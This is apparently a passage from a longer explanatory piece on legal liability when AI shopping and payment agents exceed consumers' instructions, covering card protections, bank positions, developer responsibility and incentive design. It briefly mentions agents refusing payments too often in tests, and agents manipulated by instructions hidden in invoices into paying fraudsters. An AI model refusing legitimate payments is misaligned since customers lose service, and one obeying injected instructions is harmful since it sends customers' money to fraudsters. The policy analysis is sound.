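PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds to challenge an agent's purchase. Under American law, a credit card holder can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, whether she or an agent chose the shop, while a debit card holder relies more on the card network's rules.

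In April 2026, American Express added protection specifically for purchases by agents, through a programme called ACE. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists it as the first such protection from a card network. The protection depends on clear instructions, and it wouldn't cover the altered invoice, which the agent paid by bank transfer.

When a card company reverses a charge, the shop usually bears the cost, even if it sold exactly what the agent ordered. In a Payments Association survey of 100 senior staff at British online retailers, only 41% were very confident in the rules on who is liable.

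### Arguments over who should pay

The case for making the customer bear the loss is that she chose the agent and told it what to do, while her bank sees only a valid login. In October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned customers about "rogue agents" and a "liability transfer", meaning that they take on the risk when they let an agent into their account. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan blocks outside agents that use customers' passwords but supports sharing data through approved providers.

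Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. They have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Their security concerns may still be valid, but they have a financial stake in what they say about liability.

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, discussed the customer's responsibility in a July 2026 speech quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026). A principal, the person an agent acts for, is normally responsible while the agent stays within its remit. An agent that exceeds its remit becomes responsible itself. But software has no legal personality, so Bailey asked whether the principal is then always responsible. If an AI agent is "a tool of the principal", the answer may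 be yes. Nobody would then have to work out where the agent's authority ended, but people would have good reason to restrict their agents heavily.

Bailey was asking questions rather than proposing a rule. The comparison with a tool is only partly convincing, because an agent's behavior is harder to foresee than a hammer's. Its owner can't inspect the model or know what a stranger has hidden in an invoice, so making her pay for everything the agent does puts the risk on the person least able to assess it.

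The best reason to make banks pay is that they can stop payments. They can see the receiving account and its history, compare names and hold a suspicious transfer. They can also spread losses over millions of customers. The consumer group Which? made a similar argument about human victims in a formal complaint to British regulators in 2016, saying that banks had too little incentive to prevent APP fraud while customers bore the losses. Reimbursement became compulsory in 2024. In a Worldpay survey of British shoppers about agents, cited by The Payments Association, 54% called fraud protection essential and 58% said the same of being able to cancel within 24 hours.

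A bank can reasonably object to covering the loss when the agent isn't its own, because it didn't choose the agent's model, can't see its instructions, and may have advised the customer not to use it. That objection doesn't apply to the bank's own voice agent, which the bank chose, tested and connected to its payment system.

Developers have the most control over how an agent handles hidden instructions. A New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reports. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI labs should have no immunity and that holding developers responsible for their products is the best way to ensure safety, according to 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI takes the opposite position in its terms for ChatGPT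 Wallet, writing that it "does not assume any liability" for purchases.

One proposal would make developers responsible if the security flaw was in the agent's software (Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*). But every current model can sometimes follow injected instructions, so a court could find such a flaw in almost any case. A better test would be whether the developer left out a known safeguard, such as checking where a payee's account number came from. Even that test wouldn't help a customer who runs a free model on her own computer, because there may be no company to sue.

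### Proposals for a shared rule

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, suggests first establishing what the customer allowed the agent to do, such as spending 100 pounds a month, and then checking whether the payment stayed within those limits. If it didn't, the company that deployed the agent may bear some responsibility. The firm also expects that the APP scheme will have to cover manipulated agents, which would close the gap in RUSI's example.

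Payment limits are easy to check, but many harmful payments stay within every limit the customer set. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), by another law firm, Ashfords, gives examples such as an agent that picks a fraudulent shop or pays a genuine invoice twice. Ashfords argues that customers wouldn't trust agents if customers bore every such loss, and that useful services might be unprofitable if providers did. It proposes dividing the loss according to how clear the permissions were, what safeguards existed and how each party behaved. That is fairer than a fixed rule but harder to apply, and a customer who has lost 900 pounds can't wait for a long investigation.

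A customer whose agent paid a fraudster could get her money back sooner if her bank refunded her first and then recovered a share from the developer or the receiving bank. Otherwise she might have to deal with the agent's provider, a wallet company and a bank whose contracts each assign liability to someone else.

According to the law firm Linklaters, the British Treasury was due to respond to its consultation on payment rules before the end of 2026 and then spend about two years working on new rules with the Financial Conduct Authority. Customers may have to rely on the old rules in the meantime. Digital Royalty reports that four British regulators told ministers in November that companies were about to launch several personal agents in the country.

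### What each rule would encourage companies to build

Liability affects whether companies pay for the controls that prevent losses. Suppose agents cause 200 wrongful payments a year at one bank, averaging 1,000 pounds each. Delaying payments to new payees would prevent half of these losses, saving 100,000 pounds a year, and would cost the bank 60,000 pounds a year. Society would gain from the delay, but the bank would gain only if it bore more than 60% of the losses.

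| Who bears the loss | What the bank saves | Bank's net result |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | £0 | £60,000 worse off |
| Bank | £100,000 | £40,000 better off |
| Developer | £0 | £60,000 worse off |
| Bank and developer equally | £50,000 | £10,000 worse off |

The last row shows a weakness in simple sharing. Neither company would pay for the delay alone, even though it is worth having, because half of the benefit goes to the other. They could agree to split the cost, though this is difficult when a bank deals with dozens of developers. The figures are invented and leave out the bank's reputation, which gives it some reason to protect customers even when the customers bear the loss.

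If a bank has to cover every loss, it may block outside agents. Bank of America has limited their access while it works out who is liable for payments they authorise, according to Albu. A less drastic response is to restrict what agents can do. The broker Charles Schwab plans to let outside models read balances and research but not transfer money, 财联社 reports.

If developers had to pay for every wrongful transfer, they would have more reason to build agents that track where account numbers come from and ask before paying strangers. They would also have a reason to make agents refuse too often, as some already do in tests, because a refused payment would cost them less than a fraudulent one.

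Customers who bear losses will set lower payment caps and approve fewer payees, if their agent offers those settings and they understand them. But they can't build a name check or a waiting period themselves.

A rule could avoid much of this by making each company pay for losses that its missing controls allowed. The EU's PSR will partly do this by requiring payment companies without adequate fraud controls to cover customers' losses, according to DLA Piper. If the bank in the example had to pay the full 200,000 pounds unless it delayed payments to new payees, it would introduce a delay. The same approach could make a developer pay if its agent accepted a new account number from an unverified invoice.

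Applying such a rule requires evidence of what happened. Ashfords recommends keeping a record of the customer's instruction, the permissions in force, the information the agent used and any warnings it received. The customer has almost none of this, while the bank and the developer can store it all. If a missing record counted against the company responsible for keeping it, that company would have a strong reason to keep it.
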